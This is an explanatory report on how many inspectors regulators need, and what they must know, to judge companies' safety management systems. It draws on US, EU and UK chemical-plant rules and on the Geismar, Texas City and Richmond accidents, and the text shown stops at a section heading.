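# Regulator expertise and staffing for judging safety management systems

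## What a regulator must do to judge a safety management system

A safety management system is the organised set of responsibilities, procedures, checks and reviews a company uses to control its hazards. Airlines, oil refineries, chemical works and offshore platforms run such systems, usually because the law requires it. A public authority then has to decide whether the system works. Laws on advanced AI have begun to follow the same pattern, in which the developer writes down how it will manage its risks and a government office checks. People in chemical safety have long asked how many officials this checking takes and what they need to know, and most of the evidence comes from that field.

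In the United States the central rule is the process safety management (PSM) standard, 29 CFR 1910.119, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted in 1992. It applies to plants that hold listed chemicals above a threshold quantity, or 10,000 pounds or more of certain flammable gases and liquids. The current text, in the eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, has fourteen elements. Among other things, the company must compile information on its chemicals and equipment, analyse the hazards of each process, write operating procedures, train its operators, maintain vessels and pipes, investigate incidents and audit its own compliance. The Seveso III Directive, the European law on major chemical accidents, requires a similar system. Britain's version, *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015), also covers ageing equipment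 and corrosion.

### One element followed through a plant

Management of change shows most plainly what a safety management system is for. A company reviews each alteration to a plant before making it, so that nobody introduces a new hazard without noticing. The Joint Research Centre's *Management of Change* (2017), a guide for Seveso inspectors from the European Commission's science service, counts new equipment, a different raw material, a temporary repair and a smaller control-room crew as changes. The American standard exempts only a "replacement in kind", meaning a new part that meets the old design specification. For any other change, the company's written procedures must ensure that staff first address the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, any new operating procedures, the time needed, and who has to authorise it. The company must also train the affected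 workers and update its records. After a significant modification, it carries out a further review before hazardous chemicals enter the process.

*Williams Geismar Olefins Plant Reboiler Rupture and Fire* (2016), a case study by the U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), follows one change from approval to disaster. The Williams company's plant in Geismar, Louisiana, had a distillation column that separated propylene from propane. Two reboilers, which are heat exchangers, heated the column with hot water running through their tubes. The water carried an oily residue that slowly fouled the tubes, and cleaning them meant shutting down the column. In 2001 Williams fitted valves to the pipes so that one reboiler could run while workers cleaned the other.

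The relief valve that protected both reboilers from excess pressure sat on top of the column. The pipes between the reboilers and the column originally had no valves, so pressure in a reboiler could always escape. Closing the new valves on those pipes blocked the only way out.

Williams carried out a management-of-change review, but only after the plant had started running with the valves in place. Six departments worked through a checklist, answering each prompt with "yes", "no" or "n/a". The only overpressure protection it listed was a car seal, a device that locks a valve in position, and the reviewers indicated that the valves did not need to be sealed open. Nobody recorded that the valves could cut a reboiler off from the relief valve. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) adds in its summary of the accident that Williams had not updated the plant's diagrams to show the valves,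 so a hazard study assumed both reboilers were in operation.

On 13 June 2013 an operations supervisor was investigating a drop in water flow. The CSB concluded that the supervisor probably opened the hot-water valves on a reboiler that had been idle for 16 months. Liquid propane had entered it. About three minutes later the reboiler burst. Two employees died and 167 people reported injuries.

### Why the law asks for a system

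Lawmakers could try to prevent such accidents by specifying the equipment, such as a relief valve on every heat exchanger. Detailed rules like this governed Britain's offshore oil industry in 1988, when explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 workers. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that the rules left operators too little flexibility and stifled innovation. He preferred regulations that set goals, because these can accommodate new technology without new legislation. The CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014) also recounts Cullen's observation that equipment and people can fail together in so many combinations that the same major accident seldom happens twice. Rules written in response to one accident may therefore do little to prevent others.

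The company knows its plant better than the regulator does, because it designed or bought the plant, runs it every day and hears about near misses, while the regulator visits only occasionally. The law therefore makes the company organise its own controls and answer for them. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals Standard* (2026), a filing with the White House budget office, describes the American rule as based on documented management controls rather than specific engineering requirements.

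The Geismar reboilers support the argument up to a point. The American engineering code for pressure vessels permits valves between a vessel and its relief device in pipes that normally carry flow, provided the user keeps the path open by other means, such as locks. A flat ban on such valves would have outlawed acceptable designs. The plant lacked a person with the time and knowledge to notice the problem, and legislation cannot supply one.

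This approach makes the inspector's job harder, though. An inspector can enforce a rule that requires a relief valve by looking for the valve, but enforcing a duty to consider how a change affects safety means judging someone else's thinking. The CSB argues that American practice has largely avoided such judgments, and that most of the PSM standard now works as a list of activities to complete. By its count, only two of the fourteen elements, hazard analysis and the upkeep of equipment, contain any goal. The CSB was arguing for a different regime when it wrote this, but the Texas City accident described below lends its complaint some support.

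### Who does the judging

OSHA, part of the Department of Labor, enforces the PSM standard to protect workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs a parallel Risk Management Program to prevent accidental releases that could harm the public and the environment. Companies send the EPA a plan at least every five years, but the agency does not approve or reject it. Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, enforces the state's own PSM rules. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes to companies and regulators, but it has no enforcement power.

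In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) and the environment agencies jointly oversee major hazard sites. Under Seveso III, each EU member state has one or more "competent authorities" that do this job. Article 20 of the directive (EU, 2012) requires inspections sufficient for a planned examination of a site's systems, "whether of a technical, organisational or managerial nature". The operator must be able to show that it has taken appropriate measures, and the authority may not wait for a report before it inspects. In the United States, companies keep their own hazard analyses. According to the CSB, a regulator usually reads one only after an accident or a complaint, or during a rare planned inspection.

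### Four questions an inspector can ask

Under any regime, an inspector can ask four questions about any part of a safety management system: whether the document exists, whether it meets the rule, whether people follow it on site, and whether it controls the hazard.

Aviation regulators have turned nearly the same scale into a practical tool. The SM ICG, a group of civil aviation authorities that includes those of the United States, the EU and Britain, published the *Safety Management System (SMS) Evaluation Tool* in 2019. Inspectors use it to grade each item as present, suitable, operating or effective. "Suitable" means suited to the organisation's size, complexity and risk, which goes a little beyond legal compliance. Inspectors can do much of the work of checking whether an item is present and suitable at a desk. To find out whether it is operating, they may need to go through records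 and talk to staff face to face. To grade it as effective, they need evidence that it achieves its purpose and makes operations safer.

The new valves at Geismar show how the demands on an inspector grow. An inspector can check that the documents exist by asking Williams for its management-of-change procedure and the form for the valve project, which takes minutes and hardly any training. Williams had both documents.

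Checking the form against the rule takes longer, because the inspector must know the five matters the standard lists and find out when the valves went into service. A careful inspector would have caught Williams at this step, since the standard requires the review before the change. The content of the form would have been harder to fault, because the federal rules demanded less than Williams's own procedure. As the CSB points out, the rules require companies to consider the impact of a change on safety and health, but do not state that the purpose is to find and control new hazards.

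An inspector cannot tell from the file whether people follow the procedure. The Joint Research Centre tells inspectors to visit the site, interview the staff involved and look at how the company handled past changes of different kinds, including temporary ones and reorganisations. At Geismar, an inspector who walked along the pipes with the diagram would have found valves that it did not show. These checks take at least a day and require someone who can read a piping diagram and get operators to talk.

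The inspector would also have had to examine the hazard itself, tracing the route from each reboiler to the relief valve and asking what happens if someone closes the valves and turns on the hot water. It would have helped to know that large closed valves leak (the industry's test standard allows 64 bubbles of gas a minute through a 16-inch one), so a vessel on standby may not be empty. It would have helped even more to know that a trapped liquid, once heated, can break a steel shell. The CSB put the pressure at failure between 674 and 1,212 pounds per square inch. This is work for a process engineer, and it covers one modification at a plant that may make a great many. Nobody can examine them all this way, so the inspector has to pick a few, and picking the right ones also takes engineering knowledge.

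A plant can do well on everything except the hazard. Suppose Williams had filled in the same checklist a month before the work began, trained its operators and corrected its diagrams. An inspector would have found a form that existed, satisfied the wording of the rule and matched what stood on the site. The reboilers would have been exactly as exposed. (Correct diagrams might have helped a later hazard study to spot the gap, so paperwork is not worthless. It gives the next reviewer a chance.)

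Something close to this happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, where an explosion in March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180. All of the dead were in or around contractors' trailers, the nearest of which was 121 feet from the unit that exploded. BP had completed a management-of-change form for one double-wide trailer in 2004. The team attached a drawing of the trailer's interior and measured its distance from a warehouse, but did not analyse the danger of putting people there. OSHA did not cite BP for the poor review because, according to the CSB, completing the form was enough to satisfy the standard. The case is an imperfect example because eight more trailers arrived in early 2005 with no review at all, and the standard's words "impact of change on safety and health" can be read as requiring more than OSHA did.

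Aviation authorities advise similar restraint. The SM ICG tells inspectors to issue a formal finding when a process is not operating in an established system. If the process operates but is not effective, they should do no more than record an observation and suggest improvements. This caution is understandable because, as the group concedes, these judgements may be subjective. But it may leave inspectors with the least power to act after they have done the hardest part of their job, which is judging whether a process is effective.

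### Coverage, depth and competence

Coverage, depth and competence describe what an inspectorate can do. Coverage is the share of regulated sites it inspects in a given period. Depth is how thoroughly an inspection examines a site, usually measured roughly in inspector hours. Competence is what the inspector knows and can do with those hours.

A regulator with a fixed staff can visit more sites only by spending less time at each. An office with 10,000 hours a year for visits can spend 100 hours at each of 100 sites or 20 hours at each of 500. The EU's Seveso III directive favours coverage over depth. It allows at most one year between visits to upper-tier sites, which hold the larger quantities of dangerous substances, and three years for lower-tier sites, unless the authority has set its programme by a systematic appraisal of the hazards. Article 20 sets no minimum number of hours for a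 visit, so an authority short of staff can keep to the schedule by making its visits shorter. It is then most likely to omit checking whether the controls work.

Competence affects this trade-off, because an engineer may see in an hour what a generalist would miss in a week, but it is less obvious which competence matters. The SM ICG's *Guide to the Safety Management System Inspector Competency Assessment Tool* (2024) singles out systems thinking and risk management for this kind of work, and has an experienced assessor watch for them while the trainee takes part in a real evaluation. It leaves an inspector's other skills to separate tests. It also lets trainees pass with some gaps if they get further training, citing practical resource constraints. Someone strong in both abilities might well have seen that Williams's checklist was a formality, but they would have needed chemical engineering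 to see that the reboiler could burst.

People who have studied the problem disagree about where regulators should put scarce staff and money. After a corroded pipe ruptured at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, the CSB argued that the state should employ inspectors as expert as the engineers they question and let them reject a company's plans. Others would give inspectors a standard set of questions and send them to the sites where trouble looks most likely. Still others would leave the detailed examination to outside auditors and have the regulator oversee them.

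## How few hazardous sites inspectors reach

That disagreement would matter less if inspectors visited every hazardous site often. Inspectors in the United States don't come close to this. Inspectors in the EU visit far more sites, but the published totals don't include how many inspectors do the work or how long each visit lasts.

### OSHA's inspections under the PSM standard

OSHA's yearly enforcement totals group inspections by what prompted them, such as a complaint or a death, and don't count PSM inspections separately. The CSB's count, compiled from OSHA's annual press releases, shows 133 PSM inspections in 2017 and 231 in 2018, with no total for 2019.

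The number of plants is an estimate too. OSHA built it from the EPA's database, which held 11,329 sites in March 2025. It removed 848 sites in California, Delaware and New Jersey, because those states had similar rules before the federal one existed. It then kept only the 6,028 remaining sites that the EPA places under its strictest requirements. To these it added 2,942 plants that its staff think the PSM standard also covers, including fireworks factories and sites with reactive chemicals, for a total of 8,970. About half of the additions come from assuming that OSHA's wider coverage of flammable substances brings in another 25 percent. The American Chemistry Council, an industry association, objected that the EPA's database is a poor guide, since the PSM standard applies at lower quantities. OSHA replied that it knew of no better one.

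At the 2018 rate, inspectors would reach each plant once every 39 years on average, compared with once every 67 years at the 2017 rate. These figures are the number of plants divided by the number of inspections in each year.

These intervals may be overestimates. Some of the 8,970 plants are in the roughly two dozen states that run their own workplace inspections, and it is unclear whether the CSB's totals include state visits. If half the plants were in those states and the totals counted only federal visits, the averages would fall to 19 and 34 years. But some inspections presumably followed accidents or complaints, which would make planned visits rarer than inspections overall.

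The valves at Geismar were in place for 12 years before the reboiler burst. If OSHA had picked plants at random at its 2017 and 2018 inspection rates, a plant would have had a 16 to 27 percent chance of at least one inspection in that time, and the inspector might not have looked at the relevant column.

OSHA targets its inspections, and refineries get more attention than most plants. The CSB counted eight federal refinery inspections in each of 2017 and 2018, and 15 in the first eight months of 2019. It also found that federal OSHA had made no planned comprehensive inspection of any refinery in the ten years before the Texas City explosion. In California, which had 14 refineries by an earlier CSB count, state inspectors made 12 refinery visits outside the national programme in 2017 and 11 in 2018. The CSB had not established what those visits covered, and some may have been responses to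 accidents. Still, inspectors probably visit a Californian refinery far more often than the average site, so they may never visit some smaller plants.

More recent figures appear to count only inspections that ended in a PSM citation. SAFTENG's *OSHA Industry Profile Report* (2025), from a trade website on process safety, lists 65 federal inspections and 251 citations in the year to September 2025. For the 2022 fiscal year, SAFTENG listed 66 inspections and 347 citations. By these counts, only about one plant in 140 has an inspection that leads to a PSM citation in a typical recent year, but the counts do not show that the total number of visits has fallen since 2018.

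OSHA must also divide its inspections between process safety and every other workplace hazard. Even 231 inspections would be less than 1 percent of the 34,625 it made in fiscal 2024. About half of those, 17,170, were planned. OSHA expects to make 22,040 inspections in fiscal 2027, 70 to 80 percent of them in response to events. That leaves between 4,400 and 6,600 planned inspections for all hazards in all industries. OSHA intends to continue its emphasis programmes "as resources allow".

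A raw count of inspections gives managers a reason to avoid chemical plants, because a month at a refinery counts the same as a morning at a building site. OSHA has tried to correct this with an index that gives more weight to complex inspections. In fiscal 2025 the agency missed its inspection target by about 1,400 but beat its index target by more than a third. The published index does not separate process safety from other demanding work, so it is hard to tell how much of that effort went to chemical plants.

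### The EPA's quotas and what happened to them

From 2010 to 2012, the EPA required each regional office to inspect 5 percent of the sites in its area every year. Under the 2013 guidance, the quota fell to 4 percent, and at least 30 percent of inspections were to be at high-risk sites (EPA, 2015). An office that met the quota exactly and never inspected a site twice would need 20 years to inspect every site under the older quota and 25 under the newer one.

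In 2009 the EPA's Inspector General found that more than 65 percent of active sites in the Risk Management Program had received no inspection or audit since the programme began in 1999, according to the CSB. That is roughly what would happen if inspectors chose 4 percent of sites at random each year, which would leave 66 percent unvisited after ten years.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2009) found that 296 of the 493 sites the EPA classed as high-risk had never been inspected. A site was high-risk if a worst-case accident could affect more than 100,000 people, if it scored high on an index of the chemicals it held, or if it had recently had a significant release. At 151 of the uninspected high-risk sites, a worst-case accident could affect 100,000 people or more. The uninspected high-risk sites were also more than five times as likely to have an accident as other uninspected sites.

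A shortage of inspectors cannot be the whole explanation. Visiting all 493 sites once in ten years takes about 50 visits a year, and over that decade inspectors had reached roughly a third of all active sites, which must have taken thousands of visits. They had the time to see every site on the list and spent much of it elsewhere. (The EPA may have drawn up the list late in the decade, which would excuse some of this.)

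A modest selection rule like the one in the 2013 guidance can greatly change how often a site is inspected. With today's 11,329 sites, a 4 percent quota means about 453 visits a year, and the 30 percent share sends 136 of them to high-risk sites. If the high-risk list still had 493 entries, each would get a visit every three or four years. Other sites would wait about 34 years between visits, instead of 25 without the rule. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how well the list identifies the sites that will have accidents.

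The EPA did not keep up even this pace. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Chemical Accident Prevention* (2022) that the number of sites the EPA inspected each year had fallen from 625 in 2012 to 284, according to HSToday, a homeland security news site. At the lower rate, inspecting every site then in the database would take 41 years. GAO attributed the decline to a shortage of inspectors with the required credentials. In 2020 the EPA had 35 of them, including contractors, the fewest in a decade. The pandemic may have made matters worse for a time.

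Since then the figures have become harder to compare. An earlier version of the web page for EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* reported 133 Risk Management Program inspections in the first three quarters of fiscal 2024. At that pace the year's total would have been about 177, or one visit per site every 64 years. The current version reports 472 for fiscal 2025, but the EPA now counts "compliance monitoring activities" under three laws and does not say how many were visits to sites in the programme. Inspections may have recovered, but it is impossible to tell from these two totals.

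Inspectors who visit a site may examine only part of it. In 2013 the EPA's office for the Pacific Southwest had four full-time and two part-time inspectors for 1,137 sites, most of them in California. According to the CSB, they aimed to visit each refinery every three years and study one process there for two or three days. When they visited Chevron's refinery in Richmond in 2010, they concentrated on high-temperature hydrogen attack, a form of damage to steel that had killed seven workers at a Tesoro refinery in Washington state that April. The pipe that ruptured at Richmond in 2012 had thinned from a different cause, corrosion by sulphur compounds.

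Any table of coverage would count the Richmond refinery as inspected, although the inspectors had time for only one topic in their two or three days there. Their choice of topic was sensible, given what had just happened at Tesoro. They also told the CSB that the short visit made it hard to talk to the refinery's operators. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed in EPA Training and Oversight for Risk Management Program Inspections* (2013) also found that, across the programme as a whole, the EPA's management controls gave only limited assurance of the quality of inspections.

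### What Seveso III requires, and what authorities report

American quotas apply to a region's total, so an office can meet its quota for decades without visiting a particular plant. By contrast, Article 20 of the European Union's *Directive 2012/18/EU* (2012), the Seveso III Directive, requires the authority to include every site in an inspection plan and draw up a programme that sets how often inspectors visit each one. The authority can depart from the usual one-year and three-year intervals if it bases the programme on a systematic appraisal of the hazards.

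The appraisal must consider at least the site's record of compliance and the harm an accident could do to people and the environment. Article 20 also requires the authority to send the operator its conclusions within four months of a visit and to make sure the operator acts on them within a reasonable time. If inspectors find an important breach, they must return within six months. They must also make unplanned visits after serious complaints, accidents and near misses.

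EU member states report on hazardous sites and their inspection every four years. The European Commission's *The Implementation and Efficient Functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU* (2025) covers 2019 to 2022 and counts 11,059 sites, 43 percent of them upper-tier. On average, authorities inspected 65 percent of upper-tier sites at least once a year, down from 69 percent in the previous period. They inspected 86 percent of lower-tier sites at least once every three years, which the Commission presents as a rise from 65 percent.

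The remaining 35 percent of upper-tier sites are not necessarily in breach of the rules. The Commission states that authorities set the inspection intervals for these sites through a hazard appraisal, as Article 20 allows. An authority might reasonably visit an isolated fuel depot with a clean record every two years and use the time saved to inspect a refinery next to a town. The Commission holds that such a programme must be at least as effective as the fixed schedule. But its report does not give the intervals that authorities chose, so readers cannot tell whether they were well judged or merely convenient. Several states also admitted to carrying out fewer inspections because of the pandemic, a reason unrelated to a site's hazards.

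The reported rise for lower-tier sites is doubtful. In its 2021 report on the previous period, the European Commission wrote that authorities had inspected 6,140 of 6,686 lower-tier sites (92 percent) every three years, but its 2025 report gives 65 percent for the same years. Britain was still a member during that period and had about 8 percent of all Seveso sites, but its departure cannot explain the gap. Even if every British site had been lower-tier and inspected on time, the share for the other countries would have been about 90 percent. If the 2021 figure is right, coverage of lower-tier sites fell from 92 to 86 percent. The two reports' figures for upper-tier sites in that period agree closely, so an error in the lower-tier figure seems more likely than a change of method.

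European inspectors reach a far larger share of their sites than OSHA does. The reported shares imply at least 3,100 visits a year to upper-tier sites and 1,800 to lower-tier ones, or about 44 visits for every 100 sites. OSHA's equivalent in 2018 was between two and three, or about five if half the plants were the states' responsibility. Differences in the mix of sites each law covers could not plausibly explain a gap this wide, although Seveso does include many simple sites. Power supply, fuel storage, and wholesale and retail businesses make up about a third of its total.

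These figures do not show how thoroughly European inspectors examine a site, because the Commission does not report the number of inspectors or the hours they spend. National practice seems to vary a great deal, judging by what authorities do after they find a problem. Between 2015 and 2018 the member states recorded 8,207 coercive measures. The Netherlands and Romania accounted for 93 percent of them, although neither is among the five countries with the most sites. Some of the difference must come from how countries count measures, and the Commission says that most authorities prefer to get corrections through warnings and cooperation. Even so, visits in different countries may not be comparable.

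### How many inspectors a visiting schedule needs

The number of inspectors follows from four quantities:

inspectors needed = sites × visits per site per year × hours per visit ÷ productive hours per inspector per year

Hours per visit include preparation, time at the plant and writing up for the whole team, so five people working for a week count as about 200 hours. Productive hours are the hours left in an inspector's working year after leave, training and administration, and assuming 1,500 of them is fairly generous.

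According to the CSB, California had nearly 1,700 PSM sites in 2014, and Cal/OSHA had seven inspectors to cover them. Visiting each site every five years for 1,000 hours, roughly what federal inspectors had spent on a refinery, would mean 340 visits a year and require 227 inspectors working a total of 340,000 hours. Seven inspectors could make ten or eleven such visits a year and would reach each site about once in 160 years.

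The figure of seven inspectors is out of date. California's legislature funded at least 15 more posts soon after the Richmond fire, and OSHA's *FY 2024 State Activity Mandated Measures (SAMM) Report* (2025) lists four PSM offices in the state. With 22 inspectors, the same round of inspections would take 52 years.

A thousand hours is a demanding assumption for most sites, however, and the answer depends heavily on it:

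| Hours per visit | Inspectors for a five-year cycle | Years for seven inspectors to reach every site |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6 | 4 |
| 50 | 11 | 8 |
| 200 | 45 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 227 | 162 |

The 200-hour row is hypothetical, but the others come from real inspections. The CSB notes that a federal refinery inspection, at about 1,000 hours, took about 40 times as long as OSHA's average inspection, which puts the average near 25 hours. The HSE's yearly inspection of a refinery in Britain was comparable, at 80 to 150 days. Cal/OSHA spent 50 hours on each of its three planned visits to the Richmond refinery in the six years before the fire.

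Seven inspectors were enough to visit every PSM site in California within about four years, provided that each visit was no longer than an ordinary OSHA inspection. An agency with 227 inspectors could cover the same sites under the same law with much longer, and perhaps more thorough, inspections. A law that requires only a visit every five years therefore does very little to determine how many inspectors an agency should have.

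Pepe and Vazzana's *Establishments with a Risk of Major Accident* counts 972 Italian sites under Seveso III on 30 June 2026. If Italy has the EU's average mix of upper-tier and lower-tier sites, the standard schedule requires about 600 visits a year. Eight inspectors could do them all at 20 hours a visit. Italy would need 40 inspectors at 100 hours a visit and about 400 at 1,000 hours. All three staffing levels would meet the inspection intervals in Article 20, but eight inspectors would struggle to carry out the systematic examination the article also requires.

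The number of inspectors needed also depends on their productive hours, mainly because accidents and complaints take priority over planned visits. The Californian example assumes that each inspector spends all 1,500 hours on planned visits. If inspectors spent three-quarters of their time responding to events, each would have only 375 hours left, and the number needed would rise from 227 to more than 900. OSHA's forecast that 70 to 80 percent of its inspections will be responses suggests that this case is plausible, although the share of hours may differ from the share of visits.

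The formula can also estimate the time available for each inspection. The EPA's 35 inspectors carried out 284 inspections in a year, or about eight each. If they had worked on nothing else, they could have spent about 185 hours on each inspection. Some had other duties, so the true figure was probably lower. The EPA is responsible for about 86 percent of the sites in its programme, or some 9,700 today. At the same pace, it would need about 240 inspectors to visit each of them every five years.

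The PSM standard would require more inspectors. When OSHA estimates the standard's cost to companies, it assumes that the 2,942 simpler plants need a fifth as much time as the others. If inspections followed the same proportion, with 1,000 hours for a complex plant and 200 for a simple one, inspecting all 8,970 plants every five years would take about 880 inspectors, some of them employed by the states. OSHA's entire federal enforcement staff for fiscal 2026, across all industries, is equivalent to 1,176 full-time employees. Governments are unlikely to hire 880 inspectors for one standard.

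An agency can greatly reduce the number of inspectors it needs by spending less time on simpler sites. If California inspected each of its 14 refineries for 1,000 hours every year and each of its other 1,686 sites for 100 hours every five years, it would need about 32 inspectors, nine of them for the refineries. If it inspected the refineries every five years too, it would need 24, slightly more than the 22 that Cal/OSHA would have had with all its new posts filled. These estimates depend on 100 hours being enough for every site other than a refinery. That may be ample for a cold store with a tank of ammonia, but a large chemical works can be as complicated as a refinery, and the agency would have to know enough about the 1,686 sites to tell which ones need more time.

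## The case for a regulator as expert as the industry

A regulator needs people who understand plants to tell which ones need a long visit. After the Richmond fire, the CSB's investigators wrote in a draft report of May 2014 that a regulator's knowledge and expertise "must at a minimum match that of industry". The Board's members, whom the president appoints, adopted a more cautious text that November, but the draft argues more fully for expert inspectors.

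A company that chooses its own controls has reasons to choose cheap ones. A better alloy, for example, costs more, and fitting it means stopping production. The company's engineers also write the analysis that defends the choice. An inspector who cannot follow the engineering has to take that analysis on trust, so the company is in effect judging itself. The investigators call a safety document "meaningless" as a means of controlling risk if nobody competent and independent has examined it.

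Expert inspectors may also help before they arrive, because managers who expect hard questions have a reason to address them in advance. Managers are more likely to take advice from someone who knows the subject. Former regulators told the investigators that companies value competent inspectors, although regulators are not entirely neutral on that point.

Inspectors can do little with their knowledge if they have no power to act on it, so the draft also proposed the safety case, a company's written argument that it has identified its hazards and controls them adequately, which a regulator then assesses. In Britain an offshore oil installation may not operate until the HSE has accepted its safety case. The company must show that its risks are as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further effort to reduce them would be grossly disproportionate to the risk removed. Under such a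 regime the company has to persuade the inspector, instead of the inspector having to prove a breach as under the PSM standard. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *CSB Investigation of Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2014), a set of staff slides, adds that regulators should be able to "interact as equals with company management".

### Texas City and the missing inspections

Much of the evidence about federal inspectors comes from BP's refinery in Texas City. On 23 March 2005, operators there were starting up a unit when a distillation tower overfilled. Flammable liquid escaped through the relief devices into a drum and stack that vented directly into the air. The drum and stack also overfilled, and the liquid and gas around them ignited.

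OSHA's 1992 directive made planned, comprehensive inspections the main way of enforcing the PSM standard. Inspectors were to check whether each part of a company's programme was in place and complied with the standard, then verify this on site through interviews, data samples and observation. As the CSB's staff summarise them, even these inspections did not include checking whether the controls worked. Federal OSHA carried out no such inspections at refineries in the decade before the explosion.

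The agency's priorities help to explain the gap. OSHA ranks planned inspections last of six, behind imminent danger, deaths and catastrophes, complaints, referrals and follow-up visits. It had also concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates. Most injuries at work are falls, strains and cuts, so a refinery can have a low injury rate even when a tower is about to overflow. BP had been tracking much the same measure. Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the CSB, said in 2006 that many of the company's safety initiatives before the explosion had aimed at following procedures and reducing injuries, while the catastrophic risks remained. Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official, conceded in 2010 that choosing plants by their injury and illness figures was "not adequate".

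According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019), the Board recommended in March 2007 that OSHA use indicators of process safety and the EPA's data to identify the plants at greatest risk of a catastrophe, and inspect those plants comprehensively. The Board also recommended that OSHA hire or develop "a sufficient cadre of highly trained and experienced inspectors" and expand the process safety courses at its training institute. It closed the recommendation in 2019, after OSHA had adopted a different method of inspection.

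Texas City is stronger evidence that regulators should visit refineries than that their inspectors need to be experts. We don't know what a generalist would have missed there, because nobody made the visit. The Chemical Safety Board found that only a limited number of OSHA's inspectors had the training and experience to inspect a process safety management (PSM) plant effectively, which may be one reason the agency attempted so few comprehensive inspections. Richmond is a harder test of the argument for expertise, since inspectors went there several times.

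### The pipe at Richmond

Cal/OSHA had a unit that dealt only with process safety. According to the May 2014 draft, seven inspectors and one manager covered the state's PSM sites, and only one of them had a technical background, a degree in chemical engineering. The unit's three planned visits to the refinery before the fire led to no citations or fines. Federal refinery inspections in those years found an average of 11 violations each, but they took about 20 times as long as one of Cal/OSHA's visits, so the difference may be due as much to the time spent as to the inspectors' knowledge. Cal/OSHA had declined to join that federal programme, saying it already had a dedicated unit.

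The pipe that failed was carbon steel and carried hot liquid from the side of a distillation column in the crude unit, where the refinery begins to separate crude oil. Sulphur compounds in crude oil corrode steel at temperatures between about 230 and 430°C, a process called sulphidation corrosion. The metal thins fairly evenly over a broad area, so a pipe may burst without leaking first. Carbon steel resists this corrosion much less well than steel with a lot of chromium, especially if it contains little silicon. The silicon content can differ from one piece of pipe to the next, so one piece may be dangerously thin while its neighbours look sound, and the dependable way to find it is to measure every piece.

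Chevron's own specialists had been giving this advice for years. After a sulphidation failure at the company's Salt Lake City refinery in 2002, a corporate newsletter recommended measuring every component of at-risk carbon steel piping. At Richmond, an internal recommendation was to replace the whole line with 9-Chrome, a steel with about 9 percent chromium. A management-of-change review in 2006 narrowed the job, and the refinery replaced only the section downstream of the pumps.

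In January 2007 another pipe in the same unit failed from the same kind of corrosion and caused a fire that injured a worker. Chevron told Contra Costa County in writing that it had upgraded the metal of the crude unit's piping, but it had upgraded only the short section that had failed.

Metallurgists at Chevron Energy Technology Company, the group's technical arm, repeated the advice in a formal report on 30 September 2009. They sent it to the refineries' reliability managers and chief inspectors, with a ranking of which pipes to measure first. The conditions in the Richmond line put it in the highest-priority group. The specialists repeated the warning in a 2010 newsletter. The refinery never carried out the full programme of measurements, and on 6 August 2012 a 52-inch piece of the line ruptured. The vapour cloud engulfed 19 employees, all of whom escaped, and about 15,000 people in the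 surrounding area sought medical treatment.

The metallurgists did not take part in the crude unit's 2009 hazard analysis. The analysis covered the line but did not name corrosion as a possible cause of a leak or rupture. It described safeguards in general phrases, such as using metallurgy to minimise corrosion and having effective maintenance and inspection programmes. Nobody had checked or recorded whether these safeguards worked.

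### What an expert inspector could have asked

Every refinery that processes crude oil faces sulphidation corrosion. An inspector who knew this could have started by asking why the hazard analysis left it out, who in the company knew most about it, and whether that person took part in the analysis. The inspector could then have asked which of the unit's hot pipes were carbon steel, whether anyone had measured every piece, and what the 2006 change left in place and why. Anyone who had seen the 2007 letter to the county could also have asked which pipes Chevron had upgraded.

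None of these questions requires the inspector to calculate a corrosion rate, and several would have led to the 2009 report. The draft's standard therefore looks too strict if taken literally. Chevron's employees had written papers on sulphidation and helped shape the industry's guide to preventing it. Few agencies could hire people that expert, and they would need similar specialists in cracking, instruments, relief systems and much else. At Richmond, the company had the expertise, but its managers were not acting on it. An inspector needed to know enough chemistry to work out which employees to look for, and needed the authority to make the managers answer.

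In November 2011, nine months before the fire, Cal/OSHA inspectors investigated a complaint about the refinery's lubricating oil plant, which takes its feed from the crude unit. Employees told the inspectors that they were finding more corrosion and that supervisors ignored operators who raised it. One said that anyone who brought up an issue a couple of times got labelled a "pest". The agency issued no citations, and the CSB's staff found no evidence that it took the matter further. After the fire, significant sulphidation corrosion was found in the same plant. This may be the best evidence for expert inspectors, because employees had told the inspectors what was wrong. Someone who knew refineries might have recognised what the operators were describing and asked about the pipes upstream.

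Contra Costa County's experience counts against the argument for expert regulators. The county had five engineers for about 45 sites, a far better ratio than Cal/OSHA's. All five had engineering degrees, two had worked in refineries, and another two had chemical plant experience. They audited the Richmond refinery in February 2011, about 18 months before the fire. The CSB's staff found nothing in the county's most recent audit about sulphidation corrosion or whether the safeguards worked.

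The staff blame the rules for much of this. The county's engineers audited against a database of questions they had built from the legal requirements. They could also suggest improvements beyond the law, but they told the CSB that they seldom did. The law required a hazard analysis to list the controls, and Chevron's did. On this view, the engineers were capable enough but had the wrong task. However, the county could have suggested a closer look at the pipes and nobody did, so a general engineering degree may not have been enough to see the problem.

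Even an inspector who had found the 2009 report would have had trouble making Chevron act on it. Neither the California nor the federal standard required a company to show that its safeguards were effective. After the fire, Cal/OSHA issued 25 citations, 17 of them related to the accident, and proposed fines of nearly $1 million. In two of the citations, it accused Chevron of failing to follow the industry's guide on sulphidation. The guide uses only "should", never "shall", in its advice to refineries, and the CSB's staff doubted that those two citations would survive an appeal.

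### How British inspectors examine a refinery

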